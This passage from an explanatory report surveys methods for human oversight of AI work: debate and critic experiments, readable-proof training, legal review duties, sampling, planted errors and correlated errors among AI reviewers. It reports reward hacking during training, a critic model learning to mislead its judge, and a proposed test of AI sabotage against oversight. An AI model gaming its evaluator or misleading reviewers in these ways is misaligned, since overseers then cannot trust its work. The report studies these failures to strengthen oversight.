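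For example, suppose two AIs start a long calculation from the same figures and disagree about the result after 1,024 steps. The judge asks each for its value at step 512. If the values match, the disagreement begins in the second half; otherwise, it begins in the first. After ten such questions, only one step is left, which the judge can check by hand. The method would not expose a false assumption that both AIs accept, and many arguments do not divide into steps this neatly.

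Most experiments have used a looser version in which the judge reads the whole exchange. Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story the judges had not read (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). The debaters could read and quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

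| Share of answers correct | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. This is probably because a persuasive debater for the right answer can show that a persuasive opponent is wrong, while nobody contradicts the adviser.

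*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge with one adviser. This comparison may make ordinary assistants look less useful than they are. Elasky and colleagues note that an adviser looks artificially weak when it has to defend an answer it would not have given, and Bowman's participants gained a good deal from an assistant with no assigned side. But when an ordinary assistant is wrong, its user sees only one fluent argument for a wrong answer, as half of Khan's judges with an adviser did.

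The quotations also mattered because, as Khan and colleagues accept, without them a debater could have invented a story to support the wrong answer, and a judge who had not read the real one could not have known.

### Debate without a hidden text

Reviewers of a proof or a safety document have the full text but can't follow it. A 2024 study led by Kenton found that AI judges with access to all the information did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly.

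Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) obtained a better result with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 participants for experiments about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser, and neither side had a secret text. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

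Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The improvement with debate is encouraging, but that group began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and still chose the wrong statement more than four times in ten after the debate. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could also be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each group.

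The researchers suggest the benefit extended to related questions, because people who read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about another were right 58.4 per cent of the time. But the researchers could not show that this was better than guessing, so the claim is much less secure than the main result.

Judges' confidence was also a weaker sign of accuracy than in Khan's experiment. When Khan's human judges were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate, they were right 94 per cent of the time, while Carro and colleagues report 74 per cent at the same threshold. The tasks and judges were different, but genuine quotations may have given Khan's judges better reason to be confident.

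Combining several people's answers helped more than having them discuss the debates. A vote weighted by confidence was right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debates and 65.3 per cent afterwards. When people discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0 per cent to 62.2 per cent.

The effect of debate on AI judges depended on the model. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85.3 to 79.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 72.3 to 47.5 for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. A developer who replaced human judges with AI ones could therefore lose the benefit that debate gives people.

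A method that works now may not keep working as models improve. In 2025, Engels and colleagues studied four kinds of contest between a supervisor and a stronger system. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four methods did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Debate during training

These experiments tested whether a judge decides well on a fixed set of answers. In training, the model keeps changing in response to the judge, so a weakness in the judge that rarely matters at first can later matter a great deal.

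Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without debate, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a higher score without doing the task better. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although only the solutions it was reading had changed, not the judge itself.

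The researchers then also trained the model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge to reject a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when they trained the model on the correct answers. Adding the critic therefore achieved about 45 per cent of the gain from training on correct answers (2.1 points out of 4.7). Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful in practice than the higher peak, because a developer who lacks the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

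The researchers also limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words, because in early trials its critiques grew long and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Such a limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and at first they often did, but by late in training they rarely did because they were rewarded for objecting. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

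Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to reward hacking sooner than asking it to assess one, and making the model write its solutions in numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. The first failure is a little worrying because human raters often compare answers too, though they may not share this judge's weaknesses.

The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so the study does not show whether the reasoning was sound. It also does not show whether debate training would work for a safety argument or a research plan, which may have no agreed answer to measure against.

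### Solutions that people can read

A developer can also train the model to write answers that are easier to check. This might be necessary because rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its work harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way on primary-school mathematics problems. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, often solved a problem several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds for each solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was right.

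The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They sometimes rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and sometimes for wrong ones that it accepted. In each round they retrained the verifier on both kinds, which made it harder to fool. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions that the larger model wrote when it was rewarded for being correct, although it was not trained on human ratings.

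The final model solved more problems than it had before training, and its solutions were still as easy to judge. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy for the sake of readability a "legibility tax".

Whether a more readable model is worth its lower accuracy depends on how many more of the errors reviewers catch. In an invented example, a model gets 5 answers in 100 wrong and reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 3 wrong answers in use. A more readable model gets 10 wrong, but reviewers catch 80 per cent, which leaves 2. If they caught only 60 per cent, 4 would remain, and the less readable model would be the better choice. The example ignores the work of correcting the errors that reviewers find.

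Training worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and with one of equal size the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The method also needs problems with known answers, which are missing when raters can't check the work. The 45-second limit was severe, so a reader with more time might have coped better with the hard-to-read solutions.

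Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model might avoid this trade-off if it separated its working from the proof of correctness it presents. It could then reason in whatever way is most effective and write the proof for the reader. That would suit a reviewer who only needs to know whether the answer is right. But the two versions could contain different arguments, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code, and checking one would not validate the other.

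### What AI companies use

Bodkin and colleagues write that there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using such oversight methods in production. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so some may be using these methods without saying so. They routinely use AI to review code, but this does not show that they use critics or debates to train their models.

The evidence that the expense is justified is also incomplete. McAleese and colleagues assumed that if raters caught more bugs, the resulting model would write better code. They did not test this because training one model with the critic's help and another without it would have cost too much. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate training took more steps to reach its best accuracy than ordinary training did.

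Debates also take time to read. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each debate had six turns of up to 100 words each, so a judge might read 600 words to choose between two short statements. Reading a debate of that length would be much quicker than reading the 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory, but it adds work when the answer to be rated is only one paragraph long. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers long before the output is beyond experts' understanding, and they know of no research on extending human oversight to such volumes.

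## Laws and professional rules that require a human reviewer

Several laws and professional codes require a person to review a machine's or a subordinate's work before anyone acts on it. An inspector can easily confirm that a reviewer signed, but it is harder to tell whether the reviewer examined anything. The rules therefore rely on observable signs, such as the reviewer's power to change a decision or independence from the people who did the work. Two older records, neither involving a language model, show why a signature is not enough.

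### Clerks in Poland and doctors at Cigna

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the computer's choice, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in well under 1 per cent of cases. Explanations included clerks' lack of time, fear of a supervisor's reaction and belief that the computer was objective.

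A low override rate does not prove that the clerks had stopped checking, and this one leaves out any clerk who adjusted an answer before the computer produced a profile. But the explanations suggest that much of the review was nominal. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified which data the job centres could use. The ruling was not based on how well the clerks had reviewed the profiles. The government ended the profiling the next year.

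The evidence about Cigna, an American health insurer, is more direct. Its software compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses the company would pay for. If they did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, often as part of a batch. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

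Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software matched codes without using AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it didn't keep anyone from getting care because the reviews came after treatment, though patients could still be left with the bill. Cigna's point about the codes was stronger, since a doctor adds nothing by repeating a comparison that a computer has already made. But a doctor's signature suggests that the doctor judged whether this patient needed the test, and 1.2 seconds is too short to do that.

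Members of a congressional committee questioned Cigna, and patients sued it in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed parts of the case to continue. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed health professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and to consider the patient's own clinical history. The requirement to consider clinical history may matter more, because doctors were already signing Cigna's denials.

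### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

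Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process. European regulators foresaw this, and their guidance requires the person's involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The Polish clerks had the authority to change a profile, but most of them probably did not influence the result.

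A more basic problem is identifying which step is the decision. A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

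The CJEU wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The same reasoning is useful against nominal review, since it lets a court consider what the outcome depends on, not just whether a bank employee signed it. But the judgment does not define "strongly", and a bank's records may not show how much its staff relied on the score, because staff who study every file could agree with an accurate score almost as often as staff who never look.

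Britain has relaxed its version of the law but still tests whether human involvement is real. Since 5 February 2026, a more permissive set of safeguards has replaced the general ban on automated decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, considers whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

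Many employers seem to fall short of this. The regulator contacted more than 30 of them about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. EPIC, an American privacy group, fears that the rules leave a loophole for an employee who simply acts on the computer's conclusion. The regulator's wording does cover such an employee, but someone has to find out what the employee was doing.

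Enforcement is easier when there is no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts over low ratings or suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. If an employee had clicked to confirm each suspension, the regulator would also have had to show that these confirmations were not meaningful review.

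The EU may relax Article 22 as well. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, warns that a European Commission proposal would replace the prohibition with a conditional permission and could turn human intervention into a formality. In October 2026 member states agreed a position on the wider package of data rules, but negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, so it does not require anyone to check a mathematical proof or the drawings for a bridge.

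### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand" their capacities and limitations, monitor them for malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and stop the system safely. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending and medicine as high-risk. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the first of them to December 2027.

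The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. The physicians working with a failing heart-sound system could overrule any of its answers, yet most did not notice that it was getting worse. A stronger provision covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

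Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 does not specify how much an overseer has to understand. The article requires only that the system's design make understanding possible, so a company could comply even if its overseers never understood the system well. Other laws set requirements for the people themselves. Operators of American nuclear reactors, for example, need a licence that depends on what they know. Bodkin and colleagues caution that such licences cover machines whose principles engineers understand well, which is not yet true of advanced AI.

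One person watching individual outputs may not be able to do everything Article 14 describes. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct an AI report on one patient, while a developer looks for declining accuracy across many patients and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the system retrained.

### Effective challenge at banks

Banks use models for tasks such as estimating how many borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance requiring "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Someone whose bonus depends on launching a model quickly is therefore a poor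 choice to challenge it, and so is an expert whom managers can ignore.

This standard is stricter than requiring a second signature, and it helps explain earlier failures. QinetiQ was separate from the supplier but endorsed the Nimrod safety case without having read the reports. The verifier of the Sleipner platform knew enough to propose a separate analysis of the critical joints, but lacked the influence to make Statoil pay for it.

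Regulators revised the guidance in 2026 and excluded generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). Banks must still manage the risks of these systems, but the detailed standard does not cover some of the models whose work is hardest to follow.

Regulators might want different rules for generative AI because its output is harder to check than a numerical prediction. If a model predicts that 2 per cent of a group of loans will default and 5 per cent do, the bank knows that the prediction was wrong. A summary of a customer's file has no equivalent test. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, note that a text can mislead as a whole even if no single element is wrong, for instance because it omits relevant evidence. This difficulty is also a reason to have rules for generative AI.

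### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal the plans for many structures before construction can begin. The seal means the engineer was in *responsible charge*, which requires direct control and personal supervision of the work. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids its members to sign plans "not prepared under their direction and control". The engineer's duty therefore starts while the work is under way, whereas under the other rules the reviewer may first see the work when it is finished.

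Long before AI, the society's ethics board considered the problem of having too much work to check. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had no time to check plans in detail but sealed them because he trusted the people he had hired. He had helped set the design requirements and had answered technical questions. The board still found it unethical for him to seal plans that he had neither prepared nor reviewed in detail.

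Case 24-02 applied the same principle to AI. An engineer used AI to draft a report on a contaminant, then checked the key facts against journal articles and revised the text. The engineer also used AI to produce design documents but reviewed them only cursorily, and the client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board accepted the use of AI to write the report but objected that the engineer had given the client's confidential information to the AI system without permission. It found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design.

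Responsible charge, if taken seriously, limits how much AI work one engineer can approve. An engineer who cannot follow a design must refuse to seal it, so the rule can block good designs. It is also hard to enforce, because a licensing board may not learn of a careless approval until someone complains.

A seal also ties the approval to one document, which "human review" often doesn't do. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida lawyer who said he had removed invented legal authorities from an AI draft, but the uncorrected version reached the court. In another case, AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never certified them. The opposing lawyers exposed the fraud by obtaining an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places, and by contacting the transcriber.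 Hopkins wants organisations that rely on human review to specify what the reviewer can see, how they verify it, and how their approval stays attached to the version that is used.

### Objections to oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Yet the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial system, because officials can answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. In Poland, for example, the software could be described as merely advisory because a clerk could change a profile.

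The duty has done harm if a government would abandon the system without a reviewer to cite as a safeguard. If the government would use the system anyway, removing the reviewer may only make matters worse. Green's remedy does not require knowing which it would do. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, then submit both to public review.

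In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish focused more on what happens to the reviewer. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and Elish argued that a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent it the command to close. The operators received much of the blame for misreading the situation. Gaube and colleagues similarly criticize oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

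Relins and Birks argue that a police force cannot get both the full time savings of automation and the full safety benefit of human judgement. An officer can compare an older system's risk score with what they know about the case. But when a language model writes the whole analysis, the officer can find an error only by already knowing the right analysis, which makes the AI unnecessary, or by working it out, which means redoing the AI's work.

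The argument can be put as simple arithmetic. If an analyst needs w minutes to write a summary, d minutes to obtain an AI draft and c minutes to check it, the time saved is

w − d − c

With w = 60 and d = 5, a 20-minute check leaves a saving of 35 minutes, while a 60-minute check results in a loss of 5. Relins and Birks in effect claim that c approaches w if the officer checks properly. This is plausible for a summary of a long case file, because the officer has to read the file to find what the summary left out. It is much less plausible for work that can be checked quickly. For example, an engineer could have checked the force on the Sleipner wall without repeating the computer's calculation. In their preprint, Relins and Birks argue from the nature of the task and do not measure checking times, so their conclusion that the two benefits are incompatible is too strong as a general rule.

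They also doubt that organisations can reserve careful review for high-stakes uses, as the AI Act tries to do. An incident summary may seem routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether somebody needs protection. They recommend that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific tasks.

### The case for keeping a human reviewer

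A reviewer who misses many errors may still be worth having, because somebody must be able to stop the process when an error is found. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could compensate for many risk scores that faulty software had set too low because the software did not make the final decision.

Appeals can also bring in new information, because the person affected often knows things that the first reviewer did not. ProPublica reported that Cigna refused a claim for a $350 blood test from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He kept appealing, and an outside reviewer eventually decided that the test had been medically necessary. But Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal denials of this kind, according to ProPublica. Appeals also do little to correct errors in a person's favour, because the people who benefit have no reason to complain.

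Evidence on whether personal responsibility makes people more careful is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The hiring experiment in *Check the box!* found no increase in checking. Responsibility can also help a professional resist pressure. If an engineer could lose a licence for sealing an unchecked design, a client cannot easily dismiss that reason for refusing. An employee who only clicks "approve" may have to choose between keeping up and being replaced.

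## Checks that do not require following the whole work

Most legal and professional duties to review assume that the reviewer can understand the work. When the reviewer can't, an organisation can still check the result, read a small part of the work carefully, or measure how well its reviewers perform. Each check tests something narrower than whether the work is right, and some take far less effort than reading all of it.

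### Checking the answer instead of the working

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a program gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051. Finding the factors may take many attempts, but anyone can confirm them with one multiplication. This check works even if the program found them by faulty reasoning.

A reviewer can sometimes check a claim that a plan is the best possible without examining every alternative. Suppose a workshop can make up to 40 tables and chairs a week, of which at most 30 can be tables, and earns £30 on a table and £20 on a chair. An AI system proposes 30 tables and 10 chairs, which would earn £1,100, and claims that no other plan earns more. A reviewer can test this by counting £20 for every piece and an extra £10 for every table. The first amount can't exceed £800 and the second can't exceed £300, so no plan can earn more than £1,100. The proposal reaches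 this upper bound, so it is optimal. If it had earned £1,050, the bound would have shown only that it was at most £50 short of the best.

Such a check takes minutes and shows that one answer is internally correct. It doesn't show whether anyone wants to buy 30 tables a week. Many answers also have no short check. In mathematics, a proof assistant can instead check every step mechanically, although people still have to judge the formal statement.

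The checks available in other fields vary. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that programs can verify software output, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment. There is no known best answer to compare a long-range plan with, and early mistakes compound in later steps. Their view of software is a little optimistic, since maintainers may still refuse to merge code that passes every test.

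### Recalculating with a simpler model

If an answer has no quick test, an expert can estimate it another way. The beam calculation for Sleipner A fitted on one sheet of paper and would have exposed a force that was wrong by nearly a factor of two. A simple model only has to be accurate enough to expose the errors that matter. An estimate good to within 20 per cent can expose a result that is half what it should be, but not one 10 per cent too low.

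Some tests don't need a second model. Suppose a long AI-written report on a town's water supply gives a formula for the pressure lost along a pipe. An engineer can check that the formula's units are units of pressure, and that the loss falls to zero as the pipe's length does, as it should. The engineer can also check that the report conserves water. If 120 litres enter the network each second, no tank is emptying, and the report lists 135 litres leaving through taps and leaks, then 15 litres a second have no source.

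Failing one of these tests proves that something is wrong, but work can pass them all and still contain errors. A formula with a missing factor of 2 still has the right units and gives zero for a pipe of zero length. A second calculation can also share an error with the first. If both models use a survey that recorded the wrong pipe diameter, they may agree on the wrong pressure, so it is worth measuring a few pipes.

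These checks usually take hours rather than months, but they require someone who knows which quantities to test. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills also applies, because engineers who have stopped doing rough calculations may no longer notice when a result is implausible.

### Reading a random sample

When there are too many items to read, a reviewer can read some of them carefully, chosen at random. If a share p of the items contain errors, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is

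(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 items can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The calculation is much the same as the one for the Nimrod fleet's clean record. Sampling takes little work because 300 items are enough whether the collection has ten thousand items or ten million.

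The reviewer must still be able to recognise the errors. If they notice only half of them, 300 apparently clean items put the limit on the error rate at 2 per cent, not 1. The result also applies only to the collection they sampled, so it is weak evidence about next month's items if the supplier has changed the AI model.

Sampling is weakest against rare, severe errors. Suppose an AI system drafts a million prescriptions, 50 of which would kill the patient. A random sample of 300 has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of including any of the 50. The reviewer would probably find no lethal prescription and could correctly report an error rate below 1 per cent, which still allows for up to 10,000 errors. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000 prescriptions without finding an error, and even that would not rule out 100 lethal ones.

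A hospital can do better by sampling unevenly, for example by checking every prescription for a drug with a narrow safe dose. This works for dangers that somebody has thought of, but not for a lethal mistake in a prescription that looks routine.

### Planting errors to estimate how many remain

An auditor can plant errors in a document to measure what share the reviewers catch and to estimate how many real errors they missed. Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors in a long document, and the reviewers find 6 of them (30 per cent) along with 9 real errors. If the real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, those 9 are also about 30 per cent of the total. The document therefore had about 9/0.3 = 30 real errors, of which about 21 remain.

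This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. Finding 6 of them is compatible with a detection rate of about 12 to 54 per cent, which would mean that there were originally between 17 and 76 real errors. The assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to find matters just as much. If the reviewers find only 15 per cent of real errors, there were 60, and 51 remain.

The override rate can't provide such an estimate by itself. If reviewers change only the items in which they find an error, then

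override rate = error rate × detection rate

The auditor can plant errors to measure the detection rate separately, and then work out the error rate. If reviewers find 30 per cent of the planted errors and change 0.9 per cent of the items, about 3 per cent of the items contained errors.

The choice of errors to plant can greatly change the result. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers from a machine-learning conference, after checking that a reader could detect each one. Two AI models reviewing the papers found 12.1 per cent of the errors. A short instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2 per cent. Without that instruction, one model caught about 70 per cent of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any of the reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy gets worse when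 the tables show it improving. An auditor who had planted only invalid statistical claims would have greatly overrated that first model. Both models are older than today's leading systems, so the difference between error types matters more than the exact rates.

Planting errors takes time, because someone has to invent realistic ones and reviewers have to find them. Ordinary planted errors also don't test whether reviewers would catch deliberate deception. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test whether an organisation's usual oversight catches an AI system that has been instructed to sabotage a research project.

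### Using a second AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer can read everything, faster than any person can. If two AI reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same errors, the pair still misses 20 per cent and the second reviewer adds nothing. The benefit therefore depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes, which several groups of researchers measured in 2025 and 2026.

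*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Tempting wrong options may explain part of this. But the more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistakes, even if they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated weaker models, because they marked wrong answers as right when they had chosen the same answers themselves.

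A vote among many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting doesn't identify which one.

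*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong together on about 3 per cent of questions, far more often than their agreement in pairs would predict, although the estimate rests on only 22 questions. The models' confidence may not reveal these shared mistakes either. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models got the same six of 46 science questions wrong, and models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared.

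Using a second model from another company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their texts together, which indicates how many patterns the texts share. After correcting for chance, the 20% of model pairs with the most different patterns had about half as much shared failure as the 20% with the most similar patterns. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. The relationship is modest, but it suggests choosing a second reviewer by its measured differences from the first rather than by company.

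A human reviewer may be more independent of the AI that did the work than another AI would be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three older models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs from reviewing, so these figures may not apply to reviewers.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. The reviewers were Opus 4.6, in a new conversation, and GPT-5.4. The last column shows what to expect if each reviewer had found as many errors as it did, but independently of the other.

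| | Errors | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers found | 35 | 24 |
| Only Claude found | 21 | 32 |
| Only GPT-5.4 found | 29 | 40 |
| Neither found | 65 | 54 |

Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors (57 per cent), while two separate reviews by Claude found 64. Adding GPT-5.4 clearly helped, even though it missed some of the same errors as Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from combining different models.

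The result needs to be replicated, because it comes from a single-author preprint. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison used the round that found 56. Asking Claude for a second look in the same conversation gave the worst results of the ten arrangements tested, so a reviewer should at least start a new conversation.

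An AI reviewer can also detect that something is wrong without locating the error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the exact step at which a software task had gone wrong in 21.9 per cent of cases, and came within three steps in 48.7 per cent. Even an approximate location helps a person who would otherwise have to start reading at step 1. AI reviews cost far less than expert hours, but experts have to investigate the false alarms, and reviewers given a critique may check less for themselves, as some AI judges did.

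### Using the work in stages

A calculation can be internally correct and still rest on wrong assumptions about the world, so at some point people have to try the result. Suppose an AI system designs a new pumping schedule for a water company with 20 districts. The company uses the schedule in one district for a month, then in five, then in all of them. It keeps the old schedule ready, and its engineers decide beforehand how low the pressure may fall before they switch back. If the company's map shows a valve as open when somebody closed it years ago, the trial in the first district may expose the error even if nobody thought to check the valve.

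Kasneci and Kasneci argue that people should still be able to see, challenge, contain and recover from errors. In the water company's trial, measuring the pressure reveals errors, starting with one district contains them, and keeping the old schedule allows the company to recover. For AI systems that act on their own, they recommend automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. They report no measurements of how well this works.

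A short trial may miss a rare fault, just as a small sample may miss a lethal prescription. If the schedule causes a burst pipe on average once in every 2,000 days of use in a district, the first month in one district has about a 1.5 per cent chance of revealing it. A full year in all 20 districts has about a 97 per cent chance. A month in summer also provides no evidence about frozen pipes. The company therefore has to keep measuring, and keep the old schedule usable, long after the trial appears to have succeeded.

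Reversal also has limits. If an AI system carries what it learns from one session to the next, restoring the previous version of the program may not remove false information from its memory. Some harm is permanent, and the people in the first district bear the risk for everyone else. Statoil also could not have tested its platform's walls by sinking it only a little. When a gradual trial is impossible, engineers can test parts at full size, as Norwegian Contractors did with eight wall sections after the accident.

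### Asking the people responsible to explain the work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test people rather than the work itself. The audits are meant for AI companies, where staff may approve code and experiments they don't understand. Independent auditors choose one piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study the code, results and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.

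The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members explain how the work is designed, what it does, how it can fail and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to give an adequate answer. The auditors look for understanding that existed when the team approved the work. Team members don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can.

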